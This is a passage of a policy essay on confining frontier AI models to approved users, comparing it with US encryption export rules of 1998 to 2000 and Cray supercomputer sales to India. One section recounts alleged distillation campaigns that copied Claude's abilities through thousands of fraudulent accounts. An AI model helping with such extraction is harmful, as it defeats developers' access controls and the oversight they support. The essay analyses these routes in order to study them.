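# Could frontier AI stay confined to a few approved sectors, and what would follow

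## What it means to confine a technology to approved users

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models that exist at a given time. In principle, banks, power grid operators, research laboratories and government ministries could use these models while everyone else used models some months or years behind. The questions are whether such an arrangement could last, and how it would affect the pace of AI progress and the balance of power between the people inside it and the people outside. RAND (2024), an American policy research institute, compares a model with the most advanced others at the time of its development. This year's frontier model will be ordinary in a year or two, so anyone who wants to confine the frontier has to do so again with each generation.

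More than a billion people already use AI, and developers have published many capable models for anyone to download, which nobody can now recall. A company or government could still confine only the most capable models to approved users. The American developer Anthropic did this through Project Glasswing, which had given about 200 organisations access to its Claude Mythos Preview model by June 2026, as Bloomberg reported in *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026).

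How tightly anyone can confine a model depends first on whether its users hold a copy. A trained model is, for practical purposes, a very large file of numbers called weights. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model, alter it and pass it on. With hosted access, the owner keeps the weights on its own servers and users send requests over the internet, so the owner can monitor their use and cut them off.

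*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) explains that this difference matters so much because weights are both information and a tool, and hosting lets people use the tool without getting the information. Publishing only part of the information works badly, because no amount of it allows the good uses while preventing the bad ones. Shevlane's example is DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot whose makers considered its replies often offensive. They published the model without the code that produces text, so users either had a chatbot that could not reply or found substitute code online and had a working one. A developer who wants to limit use therefore needs rules about who may use the model and for what, and a way to stop users from removing those rules or building a copy without them.

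### Four kinds of restriction

Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024) argued in *Position Paper* that the risks and benefits of an AI system depend heavily on who gets access and what kind, and that decision-makers poorly understand the effects of different access arrangements. Part of the problem is that people who argue about "restricting AI" conflate four different rules.

A sector restriction lets only named industries or kinds of organisation use a technology at full strength, as the American encryption rules of 1998 did with their list of approved industries. Under a vetted-user restriction, a company or government examines each applicant before adding it to an access list. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol this way in June 2026, at first only to customers the Trump administration had approved (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*).

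A restriction by country depends on users' location or nationality. Governments usually impose it through export controls, laws that require a government licence to send goods, software or knowledge to foreign countries or foreign nationals. Companies also restrict access by country. Anthropic, for example, does not sell its Claude models in China. Finally, a restriction by capability threshold imposes extra duties or a prohibition on any model that passes some measured level of capability, regardless of who wants to use it.

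Suppose a large hospital in Lyon wants a frontier model to search its own software for security flaws. Hospitals have reason to want this. Hughes (2026) reported in *CHAI creates work group to counter frontier AI model cybersecurity risks* that Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models had prompted the Coalition for Health AI, a nonprofit standards body, to gather nearly 100 health and industry leaders to deal with the threat from frontier models.

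A sector restriction that lists healthcare gives every hospital access to the model, including those with careless security. Under vetting, a hospital has to apply and show who it is and how it protects its systems, and it may be refused while another hospital in the same city is accepted. An American country restriction shuts out a hospital outside the United States, and may also disrupt access for American hospitals. The US order of 12 June 2026 barred every foreign national from two Anthropic models, inside the United States as well as outside, and Anthropic responded by suspending all its customers' access to them, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from a British defence think tank. Under a pure capability threshold, a hospital is treated like any other user, whether the model it wants is above or below the line.

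These rules also divide the burden between developers and customers. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) describe a long-running argument over whether regulation should target AI models or their uses. Supporters of regulating uses say this leaves developers free to experiment, while supporters of regulating models say their approach puts the cost of compliance on developers and leaves users alone. A sector restriction fits neither position neatly. The developer may build what it likes but loses most of its market, and the customer has to prove what business it is in.

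In practice governments and companies mix the four. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose an explicit mixture with three tiers, the top one open only to vetted organisations and purposes. An assessor would place each AI system on four scales: its capability, how autonomously it acts, how grave the consequences are in the field where people use it, and its declared use together with its safety record. Each scale yields a tier from 1 to 3, and the system takes the highest of them:

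T = max(T_capability, T_autonomy, T_domain, T_use and safety)

A tutoring program built on a frontier model lands in the top tier, since a harmless purpose cannot offset a dangerous capability. Toh and Jain also separate two limits that public debate tends to merge. The first caps how capable a system may be. The second restricts how widely anyone may share systems under that cap, and it tightens as capability, autonomy or possible harm increases. They put no numbers on the second limit, so a regulator would know when to tighten it but not how far.

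Thresholds based on computing power become outdated as developers learn to train equally capable models with less of it. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) report in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a level of performance that takes 10^26 operations today will take 10^25 in a little over two years, and new models could then reach it without exceeding the EU threshold.

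### Four routes of leakage

Leakage is any route by which a restricted capability reaches people outside the approved group. The lag is the time between the capability's first appearance in a restricted model and its appearance in a model outside the restriction. It is the key measure for anyone who wants confinement to last.

Independent invention is the route that involves no wrongdoing. Another developer uses public research and its own ideas to build a model that can do the same things. Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026) that it expected many other AI companies to have models as strong as Mythos within 6 to 12 months. The company has an interest in making the matter seem urgent, but the forecast also goes against its interest because it implies that its own lead will be short.

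RAND calculated in 2024 that someone who stole a model's weights would need only two more things to run it: computing power, at a cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is about three quarters of a word), and knowledge of how the model's parts fit together, which the thief might work out from the weights themselves. By then, at least one of the most capable models of its time had already permanently leaked. Research ideas are harder to guard than weights, which are bulky and can be locked away on a few servers. Ideas are in code, documents and people's heads, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that an employee can give one away in casual conversation. A stolen idea brings others closer to building their own model, though it does not give them a finished one.

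Diversion happens when an approved user puts the technology to an unapproved use or passes it on. A contractor at the Lyon hospital who runs a private client's work through the hospital's account is diverting the technology. Diversion is easier to catch when the model's owner hosts it, because the owner can see the traffic. When the approved user has a physical machine or a copy of the software, the supplier has to rely on promises, paperwork and occasional inspections.

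The last route, copying from outputs, is specific to AI. In distillation, a developer trains one model on another's answers, which passes on some of the other model's abilities without access to its weights. Developers routinely and legitimately do this to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. These figures are Anthropic's own, and the companies it accused are its competitors. American security agencies have since made a wider accusation, naming six Chinese companies in the NSA, CISA and FBI's joint advisory on distillation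 (2026).

A short access list should help a good deal against diversion and distillation, because both require a working account and a supplier can watch 200 customers more closely than 200 million. It does much less against theft, which targets the developer's own servers and staff. It does nothing directly to prevent independent invention, and may encourage it by giving excluded buyers a reason to pay somebody else to build a rival.

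### Competitive pressure

That last effect is one form of competitive pressure, which acts on a restriction at three levels. The first is between firms, where a developer that holds back its best model loses sales to any rival that does not. *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6*, a post on thezvi's newsletter, argues that if every American frontier release is slow and staggered, competitors will immediately start closing the gap and customers will end up with open alternatives that are just as good. Competition can also favour restriction. RUSI points out that a developer the US government treats as a trusted partner may gain an advantage in winning public contracts, and that this status could be worth more than the lost sales.

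A country that depends on another country's models could lose access to them overnight. After the June order, this risk was no longer hypothetical. RUSI describes British defence and industrial firms, including BAE Systems, planning a "fully sovereign frontier AI model", and governments elsewhere building on Chinese models that anyone can download.

The third level concerns customers. A bank on the access list can find and repair flaws in its software, while a smaller bank off the list does not know it has the same flaws. Attackers look for them in both. The smaller bank can lobby for admission, buy from an unrestricted supplier, or go without. When its list had roughly 200 entries, Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced security capabilities, a gap wide enough to produce a lot of lobbying.

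### Takeoff and concentration of power

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Researchers' guesses about how long it would take range from weeks to decades. The breadth of access could affect that speed because AI models now do part of the work of building their successors. If a restriction keeps the best models from the public but lets developers use them for their own research, a practice called internal deployment, it slows down everyone except the developers, whose research drives the takeoff. However, the restriction could also slow the takeoff by reducing revenue. Customers pay for the chips that train the next model, and a developer with a few hundred customers will probably have less to spend than one with hundreds of millions.

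Concentration of power is a shift of economic, political or military capacity to a few people or bodies that others cannot check. Confinement creates some of it by design, since a few organisations can do things that the rest cannot, and Toh and Jain concede that this is true of their own scheme. The effects depend largely on who draws up the list of approved users and whether anyone can challenge it. Shevlane argued that controlled access need not leave developers in charge, because governments or other outside bodies could make the decisions instead. RUSI has criticised what happened when a government did so. A White House order of June 2026 provided for officials to preview the strongest models before anyone else, on a voluntary basis, but the threshold that decides which models count is classified. The European Union's AI Office can also demand access to models, under powers set out in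 a published law. Wide access carries a different risk, because it also strengthens criminals and hostile states.

### Six questions for comparing cases

Governments have tried before to restrict civilian use of powerful technologies, including strong encryption, supercomputers, satellite imagery and made-to-order DNA. Six questions allow those cases to be compared with the AI models of 2026.

Restrictions on a technology differ in what they cover, which may be an object, software that anyone can copy, or a service that the supplier can switch off. They also differ in who controls the supply, since two manufacturers can keep to an agreement that two hundred will not. A third difference is whether buyers can find substitutes. Export control officials use the term "foreign availability" when a buyer can get a comparable product from a supplier the restriction does not bind. Where foreign availability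 is high, a restriction mainly moves sales abroad.

The fourth question is how approved users were monitored, whether by inspection, by reading logs, or by taking their word for it. The fifth is whom the restriction burdened. Suppliers lose sales and approved users fill in forms, but excluded users may lose the most, and their losses are the hardest to measure because nobody records the work they could not do. The last question is how the restriction ended, if it has. A government may lift a restriction because the danger has passed, or because the technology has spread so far that the rule only hurts the firms that obey it. Officials have some incentive to say the danger has passed when the technology has simply spread, so the date when substitutes became available is often better evidence than the official announcement.

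## Strong encryption for banks, hospitals and online shops, 1998 to 2000

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. From 31 December 1998, a US rule let American companies sell encryption products of any strength to foreign banks, hospitals and online shops on easier terms than to most other foreign customers. The government replaced the rule on 14 January 2000.

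### Key length

A key is a string of bits, each of them 0 or 1, and every added bit doubles the number of possible keys. A key of n bits therefore has 2^n possible values:

- 40 bits: 2^40, about 1.1 trillion keys
- 56 bits: 2^56, about 72,000 trillion keys
- 128 bits: 2^128, about 3.4 × 10^38 keys

An attacker who finds no flaw in an encryption method can still try the keys one at a time, and on average will succeed halfway through. Dorothy Denning's *Encryption Policy and Market Trends* (1997) describes how Ian Goldberg, a student at Berkeley, did this to a 40-bit key early in 1997, using 250 computers that together tested 100 billion keys an hour. Testing all 1.1 trillion possible keys would have taken 11 hours, but Goldberg found the right one after three and a half. A 56-bit key has 2^16, or 65,536, times as many possibilities, so the same network would have needed about 82 years to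 try them all.

A richer attacker could break keys much faster. Seven cryptographers estimated in 1996 that a $10 million machine built from programmable chips could break a 56-bit key in 13 hours, and that one built from custom chips could do it in six minutes. The custom-chip machine would need more than 10^16 years to break a 128-bit key.

Longer keys are easy for a software company to build in, and users seldom notice the extra computing. American firms sold weak 40-bit products abroad because of the export rules. Netscape, then a leading maker of web browsers, offered 128-bit encryption in its domestic version.

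### Encryption as a munition

Computerised encryption began as military and intelligence equipment, and Western governments restricted its export during the Cold War as they did arms. The American government put nearly all of it on the munitions list, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, a 2001 briefing for Congress. The State Department generally let companies export commercial products with 40-bit keys, and made some exceptions for financial institutions and American-controlled subsidiaries. The government restricted exports because it wanted to keep reading other people's messages. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption*, a chapter of the Commerce Department's 1999 report on its export controls, gives the examples of terrorists and drug smugglers, who could hide their communications with encryption.

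No law limited the strength of encryption that Americans could use in the United States. But the legal meaning of "export" included showing encryption technology to a foreigner inside the country, an idea that returned in the June 2026 order on Claude models. Foreign employees of American computer companies needed a licence to work on encryption until the rules changed in 2000, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *Commerce Announces Streamlined Encryption Export Regulations* (2000).

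In late 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's list of civilian goods with military uses. His administration also let exporters sell 56-bit products abroad for two years if they promised to develop "key recovery", in which the customer's organisation or an outside party holds a spare key that police can obtain with a court order. Many foreign buyers distrusted key recovery. A government advisory committee reported in 1998 that local security companies, and sometimes foreign governments, were telling customers that all American encryption had a back door.

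### The approved industries

The Commerce Department loosened its encryption export rules for banks first. In May 1997 it said it would allow exports of products with any key length if they were designed for financial transactions, such as home banking. Denning explains that banks did not need key recovery because the law already required them to give investigators access to transaction records, and they had reliably done so. The government gave up little by letting banks encrypt data that officials could already demand from them. In July 1998 the department announced that companies could export encryption to banks in 45 countries without individual licences. By the Bureau's count, this covered the world's 100 largest banks and almost 70% of all financial institutions.

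Vice President Al Gore announced a longer list on 16 September 1998, which the White House's *Administration Updates Encryption Policy* (1998) summarised on a single page. The detailed rule appeared in the Federal Register (1998) on 31 December. Together with the earlier exception for banks, it produced these categories:

| Approved group | Location | Conditions and exclusions |
|---|---|---|
| Banks and other financial institutions | About 45 countries, plus branches elsewhere | Secure financial communications and transactions |
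| Insurance companies | As for banks | Same treatment as banks |
| Health and medical bodies | About 45 countries | No foreign drug or biochemical manufacturers; no foreign military health bodies |
| Online merchants | About 45 countries | Buying and selling only; no foreign governments or arms sellers |
| Subsidiaries of US firms | Worldwide | Internal company business |

Nobody could use these exceptions to export to Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan or Syria. Outside the 45 countries, hospitals and merchants could usually still get strong products, but the exporter had to apply for a licensing arrangement first.

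Officials had to define each industry. FindLaw's *Summary of Encryption Policy Update* reproduces the preliminary definitions, under which a health body was any entity whose primary purpose was to lawfully provide medical or other health services. Civilian government health agencies qualified, but pharmaceutical and biochemical companies did not, probably because their equipment and skills can also be used for chemical or biological weapons. These companies could apply for an individual licence.

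The rule for merchants limited both who could use strong encryption and what they could use it for. An online shop could use it to take orders and payments, sell airline tickets or show a contract manufacturer its stock levels. The shop could not use it for general messaging, messages between customers, joint engineering research or data storage services.

Before a product's first export, the government did a one-time technical review of its encryption. Later versions needed no new review if the encryption had not changed. To qualify, a customer only had to belong to an eligible industry in an eligible country.

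Monitoring after the sale consisted mainly of reports that exporters filed twice a year. Customers held their own copies of the software, so diversion would have been hard to detect. One company, BMC Engineering, told the government in 2000 that controls on encryption sold over the internet were unenforceable because sellers could not verify buyers' identities. The paperwork was light, as the government estimated that each report under the new exception would take four hours and that all reporting would take about 815 hours.

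Outright refusals were also rare. In the 1998 financial year, before the longer list took effect, the Bureau received 1,753 applications for encryption licences and denied 13. Those figures leave out sales that companies never attempted because they expected delay or because the customer had already bought from someone else.

### Foreign suppliers

The restriction could work only to the extent that foreign buyers depended on American suppliers. Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999) tried to count the foreign alternatives in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, a George Washington University survey published that June. Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry-backed group that campaigned for looser controls, partly funded the survey, and Balenson worked for the security software company Network Associates.

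The team started from a database of 656 foreign products, last updated in December 1997. Over three weeks they posted requests for information to newsgroups and mailing lists, went through trade magazines and buyers' guides, and searched the web, which supplied most of the new entries. They ended with 805 products from 35 countries. Britain had the most, with 139, and Germany had 104. Six countries were new to the list, including Estonia, Iceland and South Korea. At least 167 of the products used strong encryption with keys longer than 56 bits.

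That is about a fifth of the total, and many of the rest still used the 56-bit American standard. The survey also counted products without measuring their sales, so an obscure program counted as much as one with thousands of corporate customers. It is good evidence that a determined foreign buyer could find strong encryption in 1999, but much weaker evidence of what most buyers used.

Brokat, a company founded in Stuttgart in 1994 that sold internet banking software, gives a better idea of what the controls cost American firms. German banks wanted stronger encryption than the export versions of Netscape's and Microsoft's browsers offered. Brokat sold them a component that protected sessions with 128-bit encryption even though the browsers were limited to 40 bits. By September 1998, according to a government advisory committee quoted by Hoffman and colleagues, Brokat had 250 employees and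 half of the European internet banking market. Encryption brought in a tenth of its revenue or less. Brokat used it to win customers and then sold them other electronic commerce software, so American firms lost those sales too.

Brokat had been in business for about three years when the US government made its first exception for home banking software. The sector list then gave American companies easier access to customers that this foreign rival had already won.

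Other foreign firms advertised their freedom from American rules. Cybernetica, in Estonia, promised long keys with no back doors. The British company JCP told customers that amateurs had broken an American export-strength key in 56 hours. Some firms sold products that strengthened American software instead of replacing it. Denning mentions SafePassage, a foreign add-on that sat between a 40-bit browser and a 128-bit web server.

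The government had reached different conclusions three years earlier, in a joint study by the Department of Commerce and the National Security Agency (NSA) published in January 1996 (Department of Commerce, 1996). The two agencies found that American software companies still dominated world markets, that export controls in the United States and other major countries were slowing the growth of an international encryption market, and that some foreign products offered less protection than their makers advertised. The NSA, which intercepts foreign communications, evaluated the foreign products, though its work was easier when foreigners used weak encryption. The Bureau of Export Administration studied the effects on industry and acknowledged that no definitive statistics existed on the American market for encryption software.

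Both findings can be true, since American companies could hold most of the market for ordinary software while specialist foreign firms multiplied. Even the 1996 study reported that American controls might have discouraged companies from adding better security to general-purpose products. It also found that customers could not measure a product's real strength and sometimes chose a foreign one because of its label.

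Nobody produced a reliable figure for the cost. A group of chief executives of American computer companies estimated that $30 billion to $60 billion in revenue could be at stake by 2000. A National Research Council committee thought a few million dollars a year was a plausible minimum, and warned that it was unclear even what should count as a cost.

### The rule of January 2000

The list did not last long. On 16 September 1999, a year after Gore's announcement, the Clinton administration said it would open exports to nearly everyone. The new rule, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000), took effect on 14 January 2000. Companies could now export encryption of any key length, again after a technical review, to any individual, business or other non-government user outside the embargoed countries. They could also sell foreign governments "retail" products,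 meaning ones generally available to the public and easy to install.

The Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) explains that the new exception absorbed the earlier ones for banks and other approved sectors. Exporters still had to submit products for review, report many of their sales, and obtain licences for certain sales to governments. Licence applications fell by 37% in the 2000 financial year. In October 2000 the Bureau's *Revisions to Encryption Items* removed the 30-day wait for exports to the European Union and eight other countries, and ended the distinction between government and private buyers there.

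### Why the government gave up the list

The Bureau attributed the new framework to foreign competition, writing that it responded to developments in the international market and would help American industry keep its lead. The October 2000 changes fit this account, since the administration wanted to match new European rules. But a survey had already counted 570 foreign encryption products by December 1996, and a presidential order that year had allowed officials to keep controls even where comparable foreign products existed. Because competition had been building for years, it does not explain why the list lasted only one year.

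The encryption controls also faced a more sudden threat from the courts. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish the source code of an encryption method he had devised. His lawyers argued that requiring a licence to publish source code, the version of a program that people write and read, violated the constitutional right to free speech. In May 1999 a federal appeals panel agreed by two votes to one. The judges did not limit their ruling to source code, because they considered the parts of the regulations too closely connected to separate. This put the wider system of encryption controls at risk, and the administration announced its new policy four months later.

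Other courts had disagreed. A judge in Washington rejected a challenge by Philip Karn, who could export a printed book of encryption code but not a disk containing the same code. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, lost his case in 1998 and won on appeal only in April 2000, after the new rule had taken effect. Bernstein's victory was also provisional, because the appeals court withdrew its opinion at the end of September 1999 so that more judges could hear the case. It then sent the case back to be reconsidered under the new regulations. In February 2000 the Commerce Department reportedly told Bernstein he could post his code. The litigation put pressure on the government, but no final ruling forced the change.

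Industry was lobbying Congress at the same time. The Security and Freedom Through Encryption Act would have removed the licence requirement for a wide range of encryption products. It eventually had 258 co-sponsors in the 435-seat House, a comfortable majority but short of the 290 votes needed to override a veto if every member voted. The administration opposed the bill, two committees rewrote it to permit strict controls, and the House never voted on it. Still, its support gave officials reason to prefer loosening the rules themselves over having Congress do it.

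Online commerce created a problem for the list of approved sectors. A secure connection uses the strongest encryption method that the software at both ends supports, so an approved shop gains little from 128-bit encryption if its customers' browsers support only 40 bits. Protecting the shop means giving strong encryption to its customers, who could be anyone. As more businesses began to trade online, "online merchant" would also have covered a growing share of the economy.

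These pressures came together within a few months, and the public record does not show exactly how much each contributed. Online commerce probably did most to make an industry list impractical, while the court ruling and the bill in Congress better explain why the change came in 1999. The government did not claim that the original danger had gone away, and in 2001 the Bureau still justified its remaining controls by the need to uncover the plans of terrorists and drug smugglers.

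### Delay in mass-market products

The controls arguably worked for a time. About three quarters of the general-purpose software on foreign markets was American, so American rules set the default encryption strength for millions of people who never thought about key length. Netscape had a 128-bit browser for domestic users by May 1997, when Denning described it. American companies did not get general permission to supply encryption of that strength to ordinary foreign users until January 2000, more than two and a half years later.

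Defaults matter because even people with a lot to hide often use whatever is available. Denning reports that the founder of a data recovery company said Aldrich Ames, the CIA officer who spied for Moscow, had used off-the-shelf software that could be broken. A government that reads large volumes of foreign traffic benefits if most of its targets never install stronger encryption.

The same evidence suggests that the controls did least to delay the people who most wanted strong encryption. Pretty Good Privacy, an American program for encrypting e-mail and files, spread around the world over the internet despite the controls. Foreign add-ons were also available to anyone who looked for them. Export law was not the only reason encryption spread slowly. An FBI computer team encountered it in only 5% to 6% of 500 cases in 1996, although Americans were free to use encryption of any strength.

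### Flaws that outlived the rules

In the 1990s, engineers built deliberately weakened "export" options into the standard that protects web connections so that American software could comply with the law. These options had little purpose after 2000, but many programs and servers kept them for compatibility with older systems. Some of the damage appeared only in 2015, when researchers disclosed two flaws, FREAK and Logjam, that let an attacker force a modern connection down to export-grade strength.

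The FREAK flaw affected most mobile browsers and a majority of desktop ones. *A Messy State of the Union* (Beurdouche, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2017) reports that more than a quarter of secure web servers still accepted export-grade keys when the flaw was disclosed. Software makers have since fixed it. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2019) found that 8.4% of the secure sites among the million most popular web domains were vulnerable to Logjam, and the major browsers responded by rejecting the weak keys. The export rules had set key sizes that only the NSA was supposed to be able to break, but two decades later university researchers could break them too.

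*No Need for Black Chambers* (2015), a survey of e-mail security, found that more than a million mail servers also still accepted export-grade keys of 512 bits. These keys belong to a different family of encryption, in which 512 bits is very weak. *The New South Wales iVote System* (2015) found that a server used by the Australian state's online voting site had the Logjam weakness during a live election, and that any voter's session was open to attack.

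American users were also exposed, although the export rules had never limited the encryption they could use at home. Software companies had found it impractical to maintain separate products for domestic and foreign customers, and many versions of the popular Apache web server had one of the weak export settings written into them.

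## Supercomputers sold for weather forecasting only

In October 1987 the United States agreed to sell India a Cray X-MP/14 supercomputer for monsoon research. The machine could also help engineers design missiles and nuclear weapons, so the American government kept it under guard after the sale. That was much closer supervision than encryption exporters faced a decade later, when they filed reports twice a year.

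### The Cray in New Delhi

India wanted a supercomputer so that it could produce weather forecasts in time to use them. The Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations* reported in December 1986 that such a machine could produce a ten-day forecast in five hours. Weaker computers needed more than 150 hours, by which time six of the ten days would have passed.

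American officials worried that the technology would reach the Soviet Union, India's main arms supplier. They also worried that India, which had exploded a nuclear device in 1974, would use it for weapons. They first asked for American operators and surprise inspections. India objected that both demands infringed its sovereignty, and the Americans reportedly dropped them.

The United States also limited the machine's power. India had asked for the two-processor X-MP/24. It settled for the single-processor X-MP/14, at $20 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*. A minister told India's parliament the next month that the larger model was "not considered releasable", although its processors were identical. He added that the smaller model met India's needs, according to his answer printed in the Rajya Sabha's *Purchase of Cray XMP-14 Super Computer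 from U.S.A* (1987).

India had few other possible suppliers, and the main one was Japan. Johnston (1998), in *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector*, describes a 1984 plan under which the American and Japanese governments both controlled sales to other countries. American manufacturers complained that Japan enforced it loosely. Johnston still judges that the controls worked until the mid to late 1980s, because supercomputers were large and few in number, and a buyer who obtained one secretly would have struggled to keep it running without long-term support from its maker.

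The Cray went into service in March 1989 at India's National Centre for Medium Range Weather Forecasting (NCMRWF). The two governments had kept the terms of their draft agreement secret, so the best descriptions of the safeguards come from Indians who dealt with them. *Fray over Cray* (Martin and Raghuram, 1996) reports that the machine was under direct American security until 1994 and that the United States barred its use for space and nuclear research. In Geospatial World's *How US sanctions spurred India to develop high-performance computing*, a former deputy director at India's space agency remembers a US-appointed gatekeeper who watched who came in and what they ran. His agency needed to process radar images that each took up to 18 hours on its own mainframe, but the gatekeeper effectively ruled out using the Cray. He places this after India's 1998 nuclear tests, four years after direct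 American security ended according to *Fray over Cray*, but his memoir seems to mix events from different years.

In May 1992 the Times of India reported that the centre had also turned away scientists who wanted the Cray for "urgent calculations" on a light combat aircraft and surface-to-surface missiles. Auerbach (1993), in *Cray Deal a Casualty of Atomic Weapon Fears*, writes that Cray's managers cited the episode as proof that the safeguards worked. The episode shows that the safeguards stopped people who asked openly. It is less clear whether they would have caught an approved user running a disguised job, since weather models and missile design both involve simulating airflow.

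### The second machine

Around 1990 Cray built another supercomputer, No. 1205, for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore. American officials argued for two years over how to keep its users from working on nuclear weapons and missiles. In December 1992 India gave up waiting and the deal collapsed. By March 1993 the $10 million machine was standing in Cray's Wisconsin factory without its outer panels, and the company was using its internal components to test spare parts. Cray could not find another buyer because the technology was 11 years old.

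A research institute is harder to supervise than a weather office, since its scientists have legitimate reasons to run many kinds of calculation. *Israel Gets High-Speed Computers*, by the Wisconsin Project, a Washington research group that campaigned against such sales, describes a similar argument among American officials over a Cray supercomputer for Israel's universities. One official thought safeguards were impossible when so many people had access. Cray, the manufacturer, thought wide access was a safeguard, because a bomb designer would not want to expose secret data on an open network. The Department of Energy came to support the Cray sale but opposed the sale of several smaller computers, because it thought scientists could work on bombs with less risk of detection on machines in their own buildings.

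### India builds its own

India's government had started on an alternative before the second dispute. It founded the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing, or C-DAC, in 1988, after the United States refused to sell the two-processor Cray. According to *Supercomputing in India* (Kuvelkar, 2019), a presentation by one of the centre's senior directors, C-DAC's first assignment was to build, within three years and for 300 million rupees, a machine that could perform a billion calculations a second. C-DAC delivered the PARAM 8000 in July 1991, after about 300 person-years of work.

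PARAM divided each problem among many small, cheap processors, up to 256 in the versions Auerbach describes, whereas a Cray relied on a few very fast ones. C-DAC used the transputer, a British microprocessor that the American embargo did not cover.

*High-Performance Computing* (Goodman, Levin and colleagues, 1994) explains why governments could do little to control parallel computers built from transputers or ordinary microprocessors. Every transputer had built-in links for connecting it to others, so a supplier could not easily sell chips that buyers were unable to combine. Other manufacturers used ordinary microprocessors, which were available from suppliers in many countries and small enough to carry by the hundred in a suitcase. The hard part was the software, because a machine with hundreds of processors is nearly useless without programs that divide the work among them and move data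 between them efficiently.

PARAM was cheap enough to sell abroad. Auerbach writes that it cost $350,000, while a basic Cray cost $10 million. The latest version was, by the same account, 28 times as powerful as the Cray that India had agreed to buy, though still far behind the best American models. Auerbach reports 14 buyers, including universities in Canada, Britain and Germany and two research institutes in Russia. By Martin and Raghuram's count, C-DAC had sold 30 machines by October 1996, but only four of them abroad, which is fewer than Auerbach's list implies.

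Other Indian laboratories were building parallel computers. Down To Earth's *Superdoopercomputer at cutprice* (1994) reported that the National Aerospace Laboratory would supply the weather service with a backup for its Cray at a fortieth of the Cray's price. The laboratory's chief designer said the two machines had the same computing power.

### A new competitor or a useful delay

Lisa Kjaer, who ran Cray's international trade affairs in Washington, told Auerbach that the American government had "essentially created competition" for American manufacturers. India could also use its own computers for nuclear work without American supervision, and could sell them to Iran, Iraq or Libya.

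Gary Milhollin, director of the Wisconsin Project, thought the policy was vindicated because India had to build its own computer, PARAM. He compared PARAM to a homemade pistol and the Cray to an assault rifle, and saw no reason to sell someone a rifle just because they could make a pistol. On this view, the controls succeeded if they left India with a worse computer or delayed its getting a good one.

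The disagreement therefore depends on how well PARAM did the work for which Indians had wanted a Cray. It did some jobs very well. The space agency found that a PARAM with eight processing units could produce a satellite radar image in 40 minutes, compared with eight hours on its old mainframe. Weather forecasting was more difficult. Lokesh Bhasin, a former C-DAC engineer who had helped move the weather centre's program to PARAM, told Martin and Raghuram that the results were inexact and the machine's performance unstable. C-DAC's director, V. P. Bhatkar, replied that the program had been written for a Cray and that PARAM had still met its targets. Neither man was neutral, since Bhatkar was defending his own organisation's machine and Bhasin by then worked for the company selling Crays in India.

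The Bhabha Atomic Research Centre, India's main nuclear laboratory, had less reason to praise either product. It had built its own parallel computers because it could not buy a Cray. In 1996 the head of its computer division said the centre still wanted a Cray for high-speed jobs, because its own machines would have to be modified to run them. This is fairly good evidence for Milhollin's view that Indian computers were a poor substitute, at least for some nuclear work and as late as 1996.

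The controls may have done little to keep India from having nuclear weapons, several of which it tested in May 1998. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998), a report by Congress's audit office, cites a Department of Energy study which found that personal computers were adequate for the simple designs a new nuclear power was likely to produce. Faster computers mattered more for refining weapons, and they were most useful to countries that already had data from real tests, which India had more of after 1998.

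Cray's fear of a lasting competitor also proved exaggerated, at least in India. The weather centre bought more Crays in 2001, 2006 and 2017. In Kuvelkar's 2019 ranking, India's three fastest computers were all Crays, and the third belonged to the Indian Institute of Science, which had never received No. 1205. C-DAC's best machine ranked seventh. C. K. Raju, a former C-DAC scientist, had warned in 1996 that Indian laboratories would neglect their own designs once they could buy American ones, and that the United States might then refuse to sell again.

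### When a threshold can work

By the mid-1990s, American officials needed a way to decide which computers were still worth controlling. They measured computing power in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. The Commerce and Defense Departments commissioned a study from Stanford University. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995) proposed a test with three conditions: some important military problems must require powerful computers, countries that worry the United States must have the skills to use the computers for those problems, and the computers must have features that make control possible.

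The test produces a range of defensible thresholds. Let L be the power of the best computer that a government cannot keep from spreading, and U the lowest power above L that some feared military use requires. A licensing threshold T makes sense only if

L < T < U

If the licensing threshold is below the performance of computers that buyers can get anyway, the rule burdens sellers without stopping anyone. If the threshold is above the performance a foreign weapons designer needs, the designer can buy a sufficient computer without a licence. No threshold works once the computers that buyers can get despite the controls are powerful enough for every use that officials fear.

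Goodman and colleagues estimated L from the machines that other countries could build and from the practical difficulty of tracking American ones. A computer is harder to track if it is small, if its maker sells thousands through independent dealers, or if the owner can add processors without help. They allowed up to two years after a product's release for its market to mature. For U, they found a group of research and weapons-design uses starting at about 7,000 MTOPS, and a group of military operations, such as detailed battlefield weather forecasts, starting at about 10,000. Their forecasts for L imply the following:

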